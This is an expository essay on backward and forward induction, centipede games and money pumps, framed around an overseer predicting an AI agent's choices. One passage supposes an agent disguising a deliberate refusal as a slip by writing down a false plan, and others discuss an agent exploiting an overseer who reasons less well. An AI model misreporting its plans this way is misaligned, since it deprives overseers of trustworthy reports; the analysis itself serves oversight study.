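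Real agents may lack perfect common knowledge of rationality, and Aumann and Binmore disagree about how much this matters. Balkenborg and Winter cite an earlier paper in which Aumann pointed out that a slight lack of common knowledge can lead to play very different from backward induction. On his account, perfect common knowledge is a special case with its own results. Binmore thinks there is no such sudden change in play, because a first player who is indifferent is already on the verge of extending the game. He also thinks that theorists who believe in the sudden change have found a convenient excuse for ignoring experiments.

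Binmore has the stronger argument about prediction. If the client's reaction at node 2 is unsettled, so is the agent's move at node 1, and Aumann settles the question by assumption. But Aumann claimed only that his conclusion follows from the assumption, which it does, and never that the assumption was true of anyone. In *Interpreting Knowledge in the Backward Induction Problem* (2012), Binmore later accepted that Aumann's claim can be justified if "knowledge" is suitably reinterpreted. *Backwards induction in the centipede game* (Broome and Rabinowicz, 1999) defends the backward induction argument for centipede games in particular, which the section after next discusses.

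### What an overseer would have to know

Suppose an overseer wants to predict whether the agent will continue at node 1 in the game with the human. The overseer knows the payoffs and has tested the agent thoroughly on its own. The agent always picks the option that serves its goals best, and the overseer is certain that it would continue at node 3. The overseer still can't predict the choice at node 1, because the agent in Stalnaker's example has these same qualities and stops there.

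The overseer still lacks information about the human and about what the agent thinks of the human. The human must be rational at node 2 and know that the agent would continue at node 3, and the agent must know both things. The human must also remain confident in the agent after its first move, even if the human had expected a different one. An overseer could check the first points by asking the human before play begins. The last is harder to check because people may not know how they would react to a surprise.

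The problem remains if the overseer is the human at node 2. The overseer can decide in advance how to interpret an unexpected move, but the agent's choice at node 1 depends on what the agent believes about that decision. If the overseer would give the agent the benefit of the doubt but has never let it know, the agent may stop at 2 because it expects suspicion.

The theorem also doesn't help once the agent has departed from its prediction. If an agent extends the project at node 1 of the centipede, the overseer can infer from Aumann's result that rationality was not common knowledge. The agent may have slipped, doubted the client, or expected the client to doubt it. To predict what the agent will do at node 3, the overseer needs a view about which of these explanations is right.

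## Reading an unexpected move as a slip or as part of a plan

An unexpected move may come from a slip, from doubts about the other side, or from goals that the overseer didn't know about. It may also come from faulty reasoning, in which case the agent's later choices are in doubt as well. The overseer needs a rule for deciding which belief to give up.

Game theorists have worked out in detail two rules for interpreting an unexpected move, both for agents whose goals are known. *Backward Induction versus Forward Induction Reasoning* (Perea, 2010) compares them. An observer who applies *belief in future rationality* draws no conclusions from past moves and expects the agent to choose rationally from now on. An observer who applies *forward induction* tries to explain the past move as part of a rational plan and predicts later moves from that plan.

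The suspicious human in Stalnaker's example follows neither rule. After the agent's unexpected first move, the human fears that the agent will stop at node 3 and get 0 instead of 3. Someone who believes in future rationality would expect the agent to take the 3. Someone who uses forward induction would reason that continuing at node 1 makes sense only if the agent also plans to continue at node 3, since otherwise it gets at most 1 and could have had 2 by stopping immediately. Under either rule the human should continue, and both players get 3. In many other games, the two rules lead to different responses.

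### Refusing a safe task

Suppose a client offers an AI agent a routine task worth 2 to each of them. The agent can refuse, and then the two start a joint project instead. Each has to pick a format for it, A or B, without knowing what the other picks. The agent's payoff comes first:

| | Client picks A | Client picks B |
|---|---|---|
| Agent picks A | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Agent picks B | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |

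The client thought the agent was rational and expected format B, which would make the project worth only 1 to the agent. So the client expected the agent to accept the task, but the agent refused.

Battigalli and Siniscalchi (2002), in *Strong Belief and Forward Induction Reasoning*, use a game of this form. The client's two beliefs together imply that the agent accepts, so the client must give up at least one of them after a refusal. Forward induction keeps the belief that the agent is rational. Refusing and then picking B gets the agent at most 1, which is less than the task was worth, so a rational agent that refuses must be planning to pick A. It must also think the client will pick A with a probability of at least two-thirds. The client therefore picks A and gets 1 instead of 0. If the agent foresees this, it refuses and gets 3.

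The client could instead keep its belief about what the agent expects and conclude that the refusal was a slip. On this reading, the agent meant to accept and still expects format B, so it will pick B now that the project has started. The client then picks B as well, hoping for 3.

Belief in future rationality allows this second reading but doesn't require it. It is rational for an agent to pick whichever format it expects the other side to pick, so under this rule either side could choose A or B. After the refusal, an overseer who relies on this rule can't rule out (3,1), (1,3) or a mismatch.

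### Expecting rational choice from now on

The slip reading is older than the formal rule. In 1975 Reinhard Selten modelled players with a "trembling hand", who have a tiny probability of choosing each available option by mistake. He then let these probabilities shrink towards zero. Because play can reach any node by accident, the players need a sensible plan for every node. The trembles at different nodes are independent, so a mistake at node 1 is no reason to expect another at node 3.

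*Belief in the opponentsʼ future rationality* (Perea, 2014) states the rule using only beliefs, without trembles. Under *common belief in future rationality*, each player always believes that the others will choose rationally now and later, that the others believe this too, and so on. Players need not believe anything in particular about past choices, which avoids the contradiction in the backward induction paradox.

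Baltag, Smets and Zvesper (2009), in *Keep "hoping" for rationality*, derive backward induction in a related way. They assume it is common knowledge that everyone will keep believing in rationality, whatever the players learn during play. They reassess rationality as the game goes on, so a player can count as rational again after the others have learned that it was irrational. Their condition is weaker than Aumann's, and it fits Stalnaker's view that players don't know in advance how the game will go.

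Most formal models can't express the idea of a slip, because they don't separate what a player plans from what it does. Battigalli and De Vito (2021) separate the two in *Beliefs, Plans, and Perceived Intentions in Dynamic Games*. In their model, an observer can conclude that the agent planned well, departed from its plan once, and will follow it from here on. They prove that players who reason this way about one another end up with backward-induction plans in perfect-information games without relevant ties. An observer can't see the agent's plan, so no move can disprove the assumption that the agent planned well. The observer's beliefs therefore stay consistent after any surprise, but the observer could also excuse the agent's mistakes forever.

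*Backward Induction Reasoning beyond Backward Induction* (Catonini and Penta, 2024) studies *backwards rationalizability*, a form of backward reasoning that repeatedly eliminates strategies that aren't rational given what the other players might still do. It lets players think that a surprising move was either a mistake or deliberate. The stricter view, that the other player must have slipped and that one's beliefs about its strategy should stay the same, comes from equilibrium theory. In the example above, a client who expected B before the refusal would still expect B afterwards under the stricter view, but could switch to expecting A under backwards rationalizability.

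They also show that, from any point in a game, their method makes the same predictions as it would for a new game starting there. An overseer who takes over partway through therefore doesn't need to know what happened earlier, as long as everyone can see the current position in the game.

Ignoring the past can also make predictions vaguer even when nobody has been surprised. *Backward Induction versus Forward Induction Reasoning* describes a game in which two players choose without seeing each other's choices. If they choose at the same time, common belief in future rationality leaves only one option for each. If one chooses earlier, but still unseen, the same assumption leaves two options for each, because the later player no longer has to believe that the earlier one chose rationally. Becerril-Borja and Perea, in *Common belief in future and restricted past rationality*, propose a compromise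 in which players also believe the others' past choices were rational in a restricted sense.

### Backward dominance on a small game

*Backward dominance* is Perea's procedure for finding the strategies that common belief in future rationality allows. Perea (2018), in *Tutorial on Epistemic Game Theory*, demonstrates it with two people who want to help a man called Chris paint his house. Barbara and a rival will each whisper a price to Chris, and the lower price gets the job. If they ask the same price, Chris tosses a coin. But a colleague has just offered Barbara €350 for other work on the same day. If she accepts, the rival gets the painting job for €500. If she rejects the offer, the rival hears about it, and the two compete. Their average earnings in euros, with Barbara's first, are then:

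| | Rival asks 200 | Rival asks 300 | Rival asks 400 | Rival asks 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barbara asks 200 | 100, 100 | 200, 0 | 200, 0 | 200, 0 |
| Barbara asks 300 | 0, 200 | 150, 150 | 300, 0 | 300, 0 |
| Barbara asks 400 | 0, 200 | 0, 300 | 200, 200 | 400, 0 |
| Barbara asks 500 | 0, 200 | 0, 300 | 0, 400 | 250, 250 |

The procedure keeps one list of strategies for the start of the game and another for the situation after a rejection. A strategy is strictly dominated if some other strategy, or a random mixture of others, does better against everything the other player might still do. The procedure removes a dominated strategy from the list where it is dominated and from all earlier lists, but not from later ones.

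1. After a rejection, asking 500 is dominated for both players, since tossing a coin between 200 and 400 does better against any price. It goes from both lists. At the start, accepting the colleague's offer brings Barbara 350. Rejecting it and asking 200 or 300 brings at most 300, so these two strategies go from the first list only. Rejecting and asking 400 stays for now, because it would bring 400 if the rival asked 500.
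2. The rival will no longer ask 500, so rejecting and asking 400 brings Barbara at most 200. It goes from the first list, and Barbara accepts the colleague's offer. After a rejection, 400 is also dominated for both players by a coin toss between 200 and 300.
3. Only 200 and 300 are left after a rejection. Asking 200 brings 100 or 200, depending on the other's price, while asking 300 brings 0 or 150. So 300 goes too.

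Barbara therefore accepts, and if the rival hears that she has rejected the offer, he asks 200. The procedure allows for a slip in its first round. Rejecting the offer in order to ask 200 is a bad plan, so the procedure removes it from the first list. But asking 200 is sensible once Barbara has rejected the offer, so it stays on the second list.

The order in which strategies are removed doesn't change the result. Perea (2014) proves that the procedure selects exactly the strategies that players can rationally choose under common belief in future rationality, if we don't also require them to update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. In a game with perfect information, the procedure reduces to backward induction.

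Forward induction has a similar procedure, which Makoto Shimoji and Joel Watson published in 1998, but it removes a dominated strategy from every list, including the later ones. In the first round, it now removes rejecting and asking 200 or 300 from the list after the rejection as well, because accepting would have been better. This leaves 400 as Barbara's only price. The rival's best answer is to ask 300 instead of 200, since 300 still wins him the job. Barbara still accepts the colleague's offer, since she can't expect the rival to ask 500.

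Both procedures thus predict that Barbara will accept the offer, but they differ on how the rival should respond if she rejects it. If she rejected it by mistake and now asks €200, a rival who asks €300 gets nothing instead of €100. If she rejected it deliberately and asks €400, a rival who asks €200 gets the job for €100 less than he could have.

### Keeping a rational explanation as long as possible

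Battigalli and Siniscalchi base forward induction on what they call strong belief. A player strongly believes a claim if they are certain of it at the start and stay certain until play proves it false. A client who strongly believes that the agent is rational gives up that belief only after a move that no rational plan could include.

They then apply the idea repeatedly. The client starts out believing that the agent is rational, that the agent strongly believes in the client's rationality, and so on through further levels. After an unexpected move, the client gives up as few of these beliefs as possible. Battigalli calls this the best-rationalization principle, because the client chooses the explanation that credits the agent with the most sophisticated reasoning.

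In the four-node centipede, the principle doesn't change the predictions for nodes 3 and 4, but it gives the client a reason for its choice at node 2. If the agent extends at node 1, the client looks for the most sophisticated explanation. The agent may be rational and understand what the client would do at node 4, but wrongly hope that the client will extend at node 2. Such an agent would end the project at node 3, so the client ends it at node 2. The agent foresees this and ends the project at node 1.

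This settles how the client would react at node 2, which the paradox left open, but it does so by assuming a particular way of revising beliefs. Battigalli and Siniscalchi themselves describe the assumptions as rather strong. They want to clarify what someone who uses forward induction is committed to, and they don't claim that it is the right way to reason.

One of these commitments concerns the agent's own beliefs. In the painting game, Barbara's rejection is rational only if she expects the rival to ask 500, which a rational rival never would. Someone who uses forward induction can therefore treat her as rational only by concluding that she is badly wrong about him. *Backward Induction versus Forward Induction Reasoning* points out that after a surprise, a player who reasons by forward induction may have to conclude that the other player doesn't reason that way. Under common belief in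 future rationality, players never have to draw this conclusion.

The result of forward induction can also depend on what the observer can imagine. Battigalli and Siniscalchi describe a version of the project example in which the client has never considered that a rational agent might expect format A. When the agent refuses the task, the client finds no rational explanation and may conclude that the agent is irrational and will pick B. If so, the client picks B too, even though it has followed the rule of keeping a rational explanation as long as it has one. An overseer with a poor idea of what an agent might be thinking will therefore mistake some planned moves for slips.

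Unlike backward dominance, the forward procedure can give different results depending on the order in which strategies are removed. Suppose someone working through the painting game removes only the price of 500 in the first round. In the second round, 400 is dominated and is removed, leaving Barbara with 200 and 300 after a rejection. The rival then ends up asking 200 instead of 300. The players therefore have to agree on which strategies are more rational than others, and on how far down the ranking to go after each surprise. An overseer who removes strategies in a different order from the agent may misread the agent's next move even if both accept forward induction.

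### The same outcome but different plans

In perfect-information games without relevant ties, both rules lead to the backward-induction outcome. Common belief in future rationality gives the backward-induction strategies, including the choices at off-path nodes. Forward induction gives the same path, as Pierpaolo Battigalli proved in 1997. Asheim and Brunnschweiler note that this holds even when a player moves more than once, a case in which their own elimination procedure stops early. Guarino's *Revealing Sequential Rationality and Forward Induction* (2023) derives the backward-induction outcome from a forward-induction procedure that uses only the order of each player's preferences.

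Perea derives Battigalli's theorem from the more general result that any outcome possible under forward induction is also possible under common belief in future rationality. In a perfect-information game without relevant ties, common belief in future rationality allows only one outcome, so forward induction must lead to the same one. The project example doesn't have perfect information, because the two sides pick formats without seeing each other's choice. There, belief in future rationality allows several outcomes, and forward induction selects (3,1) from them.

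The theorem covers only what happens if everyone does as predicted. Perea shows this with another kind of centipede, presented here as a project between an agent and a client that loses value the longer it goes on:

| Where the project ends | Who chooses there | Agent gets | Client gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Node 1 | Agent | 3 | 3 |
| Node 2 | Client | 2 | 2 |
| Node 3 | Agent | 1 | 1 |
| Node 4 | Client | 0 | 4 |
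| Nobody ends it | – | 4 | 0 |

Both rules predict that the agent ends the project immediately. If it extends the project instead, a client who believes in future rationality expects it to end the project at node 3, so the client ends it at node 2 and gets 2 instead of 1. A client who uses forward induction reasons that the agent gave up 3 by extending and can only do better by getting 4, which requires that nobody ends the project. This client concludes that the agent plans to extend at node 3, and therefore extends at node 2, expecting to end the project at node 4 and get 4.

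Either rule can be used to predict the first move of such a game. After a surprise, though, the overseer is at a node the theorem doesn't cover, and the two rules may lead to opposite actions. In this project, extending at node 2 is worth 4*p* + 1 × (1 − *p*) to the client, where *p* is the chance that the agent extends again. That exceeds 2 if *p* is more than one third, so the client should extend even if it thinks a slip is somewhat more likely than a plan.

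The client needs more confidence in the project with the two formats. If an agent that refused deliberately picks A and one that slipped picks B, the client should pick A only if it is more than 75% sure that the refusal was deliberate, so deliberate refusals must be more than three times as common as slips. If the agent refuses one offer in a hundred by accident, it would have to refuse more than three in a hundred on purpose.

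How the overseer interprets unexpected moves also affects whether the agent makes them. If the agent knows that the client uses forward induction, it refuses the safe task and gets 3, while the client gets 1. If it knows that the client would treat a refusal as a slip and pick B, it accepts the task and both get 2. The client is therefore better off being known to treat refusals as slips.

### What would count as evidence

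The overseer can first check whether the move could have paid off by comparing what the agent gave up with the most it could still get. If the colleague had offered Barbara €450, rejecting the offer could not have been rational at any price, because the painting job could bring her at most €400. If she rejected it anyway, a rival using forward induction would have no guidance about her next move and could reasonably ask €200, €300 or €400. Under belief in future rationality, he would still ask €200. But when a move could not have paid off whatever the agent expected, the overseer should also consider whether the agent's reasoning is faulty or whether it wants something else.

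If the move could have left the agent better off, the amount it gave up is evidence both for and against a plan. An agent that gives up a task worth 2 for a project worth 3 must be at least 67% sure that the client will pick A. If the task were worth 2.9, it would have to be about 97% sure. Forward induction allows either expectation, however far-fetched, but the overseer can ask whether the agent had any grounds for it. On the other hand, an agent that takes more care over important decisions is less likely to slip when it has more to lose. An unexpected move that gives up a lot is therefore stronger evidence of a plan if the agent had good reason to expect the response it needed, and weaker evidence if it didn't.

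An unexpected move is less likely to be a slip if it is repeated, because the trembling-hand model treats mistakes as rare and independent. If the agent slips on one choice in a hundred, the chance that it slips on two particular choices in a row is one in 10,000. But the overseer also has to consider how many choices the agent has made, because the same agent would make about two slips in two hundred choices without any plan.

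It is more informative to look at where the surprises occur. An agent that refuses tasks by accident should do so about as often when no profitable project follows as when one does. An agent with a plan should refuse only when there is something to gain. An overseer who controls the offers can vary what comes after a refusal and compare the rates. If the agent keeps making refusals that can't pay off, neither a rare slip nor a plan is a good explanation, and the overseer has to reconsider the agent's goals or its rationality. (Learning about these from a long record raises problems of its own, which come later.)

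The most direct way for an overseer to detect a slip would be to compare the agent's move with a plan it wrote down beforehand, since a slip in Battigalli and De Vito's sense is a gap between plan and behavior. This works only if the written plan is the agent's real plan. An agent that wants a deliberate refusal to look like a slip has a reason to write down that it will accept.

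## Decision problems in which a weaker assumption is enough

In some problems, backward induction gives the right first move even if nobody can tell what the agent would do after an irrational one, so an overseer doesn't need a rule for interpreting unexpected moves. In *Grappling With the Centipede*, Rabinowicz (1998) defended the method for such problems. He accepted the critics' objection that an irrational move can undermine confidence in a player's later rationality, and also the worry that a long run of irrational moves may weaken the player's own disposition to choose well.

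The problems he had in mind are BI-terminating, which means that at each node backward induction prescribes a move that ends the problem. The four-node centipede is BI-terminating, because the prescribed move is always to end the project. The game between the agent and the human in Stalnaker's counterexample is not BI-terminating, because backward induction prescribes continuing at node 1, and the human then has to choose.

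According to Gustafsson and Rabinowicz, such problems need only the weaker assumption that, at every node that rational moves can reach, the agent remains rational and still trusts itself to choose rationally at later nodes of this kind. The assumption doesn't cover other nodes, so after an irrational move the agent may recover, blunder again or lose all trust in its own judgment.

### Circular preferences and money pumps

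The simplest examples have a single agent with cyclic preferences, which prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, shows how an ordinary coffee drinker could have such preferences. She can't taste the difference between one and two lumps of sugar, or between two and three, and she prefers less sugar when she can't taste a difference. She can taste the difference between one lump and three, and she prefers three because she likes sweet coffee. So she prefers one lump to two, two to three, and three to one.

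An AI agent could get into the same position by comparing suppliers on several criteria. Suppose it ranks three suppliers, from best to worst, as A, B, C on price; B, C, A on speed; and C, A, B on quality, and prefers whichever of two suppliers wins on more criteria. A beats B on price and quality, B beats C on price and speed, and C beats A on speed and quality. Such a cycle can occur even with larger majorities. Rabinowicz describes a hundred options ranked on a hundred criteria, where each option loses to the next on ninety-nine criteria and the last loses to the first on ninety-nine.

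A money pump is a series of offers that leads an agent to pay for something it could have kept for free. Gustafsson requires the agent to know the whole series in advance. The standard pump from the first section then fails, because an agent that uses backward induction accepts only the first swap. Many philosophers concluded that foresight protects agents with cyclic preferences from money pumps. Rabinowicz had argued this too, but in 1997 he discovered a pump that works against an agent using backward induction. That pump is not BI-terminating, but the one he and Gustafsson published in 2020 is.

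### The Upfront Money Pump

The agent starts with A, and a trader makes up to three offers. Accepting any of them ends the problem:

| Offer | If the agent accepts | If the agent refuses |
|---|---|---|
| First | It has A minus a small fee | The trader makes the second offer |
| Second | It has B | The trader makes the third offer |
| Third | It has C | It keeps A for free |

Accepting the first offer would just give money away. The fee is small enough that the agent still prefers A minus the fee to B.

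At the third offer, the agent would swap A for C. The second offer is therefore a choice between B and C, and it would take B. That makes the first offer a choice between A minus the fee and B, so the agent pays the fee. It could have kept A without paying by refusing all three offers.

Gustafsson and Rabinowicz then derive the same first move from the weaker assumption:

1. Suppose that refusing the first offer is rational. Rational moves can then reach the second offer, so the agent is still rational there.
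2. Suppose that refusing the second offer would also be rational. Rational moves can then reach the third offer, so the agent expects to choose rationally at that point and swap A for C.
3. Refusing the second offer would therefore lead to C, while accepting it gives B. The agent prefers B, so refusing isn't rational after all. The supposition in step 2 is false, and the agent would accept the second offer.
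4. At the first offer, the agent expects this. Refusing would lead to B, and accepting gives A minus the fee, which the agent prefers. Refusing the first offer therefore isn't rational, which contradicts step 1.

The proof relies on predictions of the agent's choices at the later offers only under the assumption that the agent reaches them rationally. Once step 4 refutes that assumption, we no longer know what the agent would do at the second offer, but we don't need to. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz argue that nothing rules out accepting the first offer as a rational choice, so the agent isn't necessarily left without one. Accepting is clearly rational if the agent expects that it would take B after a refusal, as it well might.

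Under the weaker assumption, an agent can't escape by predicting its own bad behavior. If it expected to turn down all three offers, refusing the first would be rational, because that would get it A for free. But after a rational refusal, the agent would still be rational at the second offer, where it would take B, contrary to its expectation. The weaker assumption is false of an AI agent whose reasoning gets worse during a long task, even though all its moves so far have been good.

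The trader can make the loss as large as it likes. Suppose that, at every step around the cycle, the agent would pay one cent more for the option it prefers, however much it is already paying. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz describe a sequence of about a hundred million offers in which the last costs one cent and each earlier one costs a cent more than the next. An agent that uses backward induction accepts the first offer, paying $1,000,000.02 to keep A.

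### A trader who repeats refused offers

The pump from 1997, which Gustafsson and Rabinowicz call the Money Pump with Repeated Offers, also has three rounds. The trader first offers C for A. If the agent accepts, the next offer is B for C, and after that A minus a fee for B. If the agent refuses an offer, the trader repeats it in the next round. What the agent ends up with depends only on how many offers it accepts:

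| Offers accepted | The agent ends up with |
|---|---|
| None | A |
| One | C |
| Two | B |
| Three | A minus the fee |

The agent prefers to accept the last offer, whatever it did earlier. If it accepted the first offer, accepting the second leads to A minus the fee and refusing leads to B, so it accepts. If it refused the first offer, accepting the second leads to B and refusing leads to C, so it also accepts. In the first round, it expects A minus the fee if it accepts and B if it refuses, so it accepts. It therefore accepts all three offers and pays a fee to end up with A, which it already had.

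We can now try the earlier proof. Suppose that refusing in the first round is rational, so the agent stays rational. If refusing in the second round were also rational, the agent would then accept in the last round and get C. Accepting in the second round guarantees at least C and may lead to B, so accepting can't be irrational. The agent would therefore still be rational after accepting, and would accept again in the last round and get B. That makes refusing in the second round the worse choice, which contradicts the assumption that it was rational. So if refusing in the first round is rational, it leads to B.

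To get a contradiction, we would have to show that accepting the first offer leads to something better than B. It leads to A minus the fee if the agent stays rational. But accepting may itself be irrational, since we have supposed only that refusing is rational. In that case, the weaker assumption doesn't determine what the agent does next. If the agent expects that it would refuse the other two offers and be left with C, it does better to refuse the first offer, so we get no contradiction.

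This gap doesn't arise in the Upfront Money Pump. Accepting the first offer gives the agent A minus the fee and leaves it nothing more to decide, so its later state of mind can't change what the move is worth. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz add that a similar proof works in some problems where the prescribed move isn't final. It is enough that this move would turn out better than a rational alternative no matter which moves followed it.

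Rabinowicz (2001), in *A centipede for intransitive preferrers*, had already found a BI-terminating problem in which cyclic preferences lead to a loss. The agent can swap A for B, then B for C, then C for A plus a bonus, and any refusal ends the problem. The bonus is small enough that the agent would rather keep C, so it would refuse the last swap. It would therefore refuse the second swap to keep B, and so it refuses the first to keep A. It misses the bonus but pays nothing. Rabinowicz thought at the time that exploiting such an agent would require a problem that isn't BI-terminating. The Upfront Money Pump disproved this by replacing the missed bonus with a fee.

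Gustafsson and Rabinowicz also consider Tom Dougherty's money pump, which doesn't use backward induction. The agent starts with one unit each of A, B and C, and prefers to accept each trade whether or not it accepts the others. They object that the pump works only if accepting one trade doesn't affect the agent's later choices. An agent that has become irrational might turn down a later trade precisely because it prefers to accept it.

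### Paying to avoid information

The same kind of problem can exploit agents whose preferences are not cyclic. *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking* (Elga and Gustafsson, 2026) constructs one for agents that treat known and unknown odds differently. In its example, there are three medical procedures, each of which will either cure the patient or kill them. One has a known success rate of 50%. The other two are new, and all anyone knows is that exactly one of them would work for this patient. Someone who prefers the first procedure to each of the new ones is ambiguity-averse.

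The pump uses bets, all with the same prize, on whether a coin lands heads and whether extraterrestrial life exists. An ambiguity-averse agent prefers betting on heads to betting on life, and prefers betting against heads to betting against life. Suppose the agent is about to learn whether the two claims have the same truth value.

If they have the same truth value, the bets on heads and on life win in exactly the same cases, so the agent no longer prefers either. If they differ, the bet on heads wins exactly when the bet against life does, and the bet on life wins exactly when the bet against heads does. The agent then has two possibilities:

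- It finds the bet on life at least as good as the bet on heads. Its original preference for heads then disappears or reverses whatever it learns.
- It still prefers the bet on heads. That bet is now equivalent to the bet against life, so it prefers betting against life to betting against heads, although it originally preferred the opposite. If the truth values match, it has no preference between these two bets either.

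In both cases, the agent now prefers bet X to bet Y but knows that it will find Y at least as good once it has the information. Elga and Gustafsson call this an anticipated preference reversal and use it to build a money pump. The agent starts with X minus a tiny charge. A trader offers to end the matter immediately for a second tiny charge. If the agent refuses, it learns whether the truth values match and can then swap its bet for Y.

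The first charge makes Y strictly better than the agent's bet once the agent has the information, even if it would otherwise have been indifferent. The two charges together are too small to make it prefer Y before it has the information. Suppose that refusing the trader's first offer is rational. The agent then chooses rationally after learning the answer, so it swaps to Y. But it can foresee this swap, and at the start it prefers X minus two charges to Y, so refusing wasn't rational. The agent therefore pays to avoid the information, although it could have kept its original bet by refusing both offers.

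Elga and Gustafsson assume that the agent chooses rationally at every node it can reach without an irrational choice, and that it knows this and takes it into account. They make no assumption about what it would do, or expect itself to do, after an irrational choice. They also make several assumptions about its preferences. It can compare any two bets, and its comparisons are transitive, which excludes cycles. Its preferences over final outcomes don't change, and once it has ruled out a possibility, it ignores what the bets would have paid in that case. A small enough charge can make any bet slightly worse without reversing a strict preference.

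These conditions leave several ways to avoid the money pump. Some theories of ambiguity allow an agent to find two options incomparable, although Gustafsson has separate pumps for such agents. An agent that sticks to an earlier plan could refuse both offers and keep its bet. Elga and Gustafsson also leave open whether being vulnerable to a money pump proves that an agent is irrational. Rabinowicz doubted that it does, even after finding the pump with repeated offers. An overseer doesn't need to settle that question to predict from this result that an agent with these preferences would pay a small amount to avoid free information.

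### The centipede with a weaker assumption

In the centipede, the trust has to extend to the other side. The version by Broome and Rabinowicz assumes a common belief in rationality at the start, and assumes that it lasts as long as nobody makes an irrational move. In the four-node project between the agent and the client, this leads to the following argument:

1. Suppose that extending at node 1 is rational. The common belief then still holds at node 2.
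2. Suppose that extending at node 2 would be rational too, so that the belief still holds at node 3.
3. If extending at node 3 were also rational, the client would be rational at node 4 and end the project. The agent would get 3 instead of the 4 it could have had at node 3, so extending there isn't rational. The agent would end the project at node 3.
4. The client at node 2 would expect this and prefer 4 to 3, so extending there isn't rational either. The client would end the project.
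5. The agent at node 1 expects this and prefers 2 to 1. Extending at node 1 isn't rational, which contradicts step 1.

If the agent extends anyway, the client may then believe anything. This removes the contradiction that critics found in ordinary backward induction. It also prevents the agent from profiting by seeming irrational, because if trying this were rational, the common belief would still hold and the client would not be fooled.

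Broome and Rabinowicz assume that only an irrational move can destroy the client's belief that the agent is rational. This is the weak point, because a client may mistake a clever move for a stupid one. In Asheim and Brunnschweiler's three-node game, extending once can be rational and still destroy the client's confidence. The assumption therefore suits a client that can tell whether a surprising move was rational, which an overseer who reasons less well than the agent may be unable to do.

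Aumann's 1998 argument from the first section gives the same first move, but it doesn't depend on what would happen after an irrational move. It needs only common knowledge of material rationality at the start. If the last node that play could reach were any node after the first, play should already have ended at the node before it.

Timing matters in this proof. Aumann gives an example with three nodes, in which the project has the same payoffs as before, but extending at node 3 ends it with 3 for the agent and 6 for the client. There are three possible states:

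| State | Agent at node 1 | Client at node 2 | Agent at node 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | extends | extends | ends |
| 2 | ends | would extend | would extend |
| 3 | ends | would end | would extend |

State 1 is the actual one, but at the start the client can't tell it from state 2. At node 2 the client extends the project and gets 3, when ending it would have brought 4. This counts as rational given what the client knew at the start. It didn't know then that ending was better, because extending at node 2 would have led to 6 in state 2. But play never reaches node 2 in state 2, so when the client has to choose there, it can rule out state 2 and knows that ending the project brings more.

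Aumann therefore judges each choice by what the player knows when making it. His 1995 theorem could use the cruder standard of judging choices only by what players knew at the start, because it assumed rationality at every node. The 1998 theorem fails under that standard. The 1998 theorem also holds for players who weigh their options by probability, but common knowledge must still mean absolute certainty, not just very high probability.

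### Which dealings with an AI agent have this form

A prisoner's dilemma that the agent and the client repeat a known number of times is not BI-terminating. Backward induction prescribes defecting in every round, but defecting in the first round doesn't end the game.

The proof by contradiction then runs into the same difficulty as with the persistent trader. Suppose there are three rounds, the client cooperates in the first, and cooperating is rational for the agent. If we grant that both sides would defect in the last two rounds, the agent gets 2 + 1 + 1 = 4. Defecting in the first round brings at least 3 + 1 + 1 = 5 if the agent keeps defecting. But defecting might be irrational, and then the weaker assumption doesn't guarantee that the agent would continue to defect. It might cooperate twice with a client who defects and get only 3 + 0 + 0 = 3.

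Sobel (1993), in *Backward-Induction Arguments*, tries to restore the argument for repeated dilemmas by strengthening its assumptions. These assumptions must cover what players would do and expect after cooperation, even if that cooperation never takes place. Sobel stresses that the result has limited implications for ordinary, imperfect players. *Decision-making and the backward induction argument* uses the weaker premise described earlier and also concludes that two initially rational players would decide to defect throughout.

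An overseer can't tell from the options alone whether an interaction with an AI agent is BI-terminating, because the moves that backward induction prescribes also depend on the payoffs. When the client's payoff for completing the four-node project rises from 5 to 7, as in the first section, the tree of options stays the same but the problem is no longer BI-terminating.

The weaker assumption is enough for a series of contract offers if signing any of them leaves the agent with no further choices and backward induction prescribes signing at each stage. If backward induction prescribes waiting for a better contract, the weaker assumption may still be enough, for example when waiting guarantees the agent more than the current offer whatever it does later. But signing a contract often leaves the agent with further choices, such as how carefully to do the work, so contract offers often fail the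 first condition.

A task that the agent can stop is BI-terminating if backward induction prescribes stopping at every checkpoint and the agent has nothing more to decide once it stops. The problem is not BI-terminating if the client can restart the task or ask the agent to help with the handover. Similarly, a refusal isn't final when a user can rephrase the request and try again, as the persistent trader does. In negotiations and long programming jobs, almost every move leads to another choice by the same agent, so this defence applies to few of them as a whole.

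An overseer can make some decisions final, for instance by letting a refusal stand or closing the session when the agent stops. The agent's choice then depends less on what it expects it would do after a mistake. But an agent or a client that can end a project at any point may end it too early, as in the centipede game.

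## Agents whose preferences change or who keep to earlier plans

An overseer can settle some of an agent's later choices in advance, for instance by treating a refusal as final. The agent may try to do the same by making a plan and keeping to it. Backward induction rules this out because it assumes that the agent chooses afresh at each node, based on the preferences it has at that node.

Gustafsson calls the underlying principle decision-tree separability. Under this principle, whether an option at a choice node is rational depends only on the parts of the tree that the agent can still reach from there. An agent that follows it may have a perfect memory and use what it has learned, but it gives no weight to missed opportunities or to its earlier plans.

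### A small reward soon or a larger one later

Suppose an AI agent can take a reward of 10 at time 1 or wait and take 16 at time 2. It values a reward by dividing its size by 1 plus the delay:

| | 10 at time 1 | 16 at time 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Seen from time 0 | 10/2 = 5 | 16/3 = 5.33 |
| Seen from time 1 | 10/1 = 10 | 16/2 = 8 |

At time 0 the agent would rather wait, and at time 1 it would rather take the 10, though it has learned nothing in between. Economists call this way of valuing rewards hyperbolic discounting. Impatience alone doesn't produce the reversal. An agent that halved a reward's value for every unit of delay would be just as impatient about the first reward, but it would prefer the 10 at both times (5 against 4 at time 0, and 10 against 8 at time 1).

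In 1955, the economist Robert Strotz analysed preferences that reverse over time. Peter Hammond later contrasted naive with sophisticated choice, and the philosopher Edward McClennen added resolute choice in 1990.

- A *naive* agent follows the plan that looks best now, without predicting whether it will carry it out. At time 0 it plans to wait, and at time 1 it takes the 10.
- A *sophisticated* agent predicts its later choices and adapts to them, as backward induction assumes. It knows at time 0 that it will take the 10. If it can't do anything about that, it gets the same reward as the naive agent.
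- A *resolute* agent picks the plan that looks best at time 0 and keeps to it, even though it would prefer the 10 at time 1. It gets the 16.

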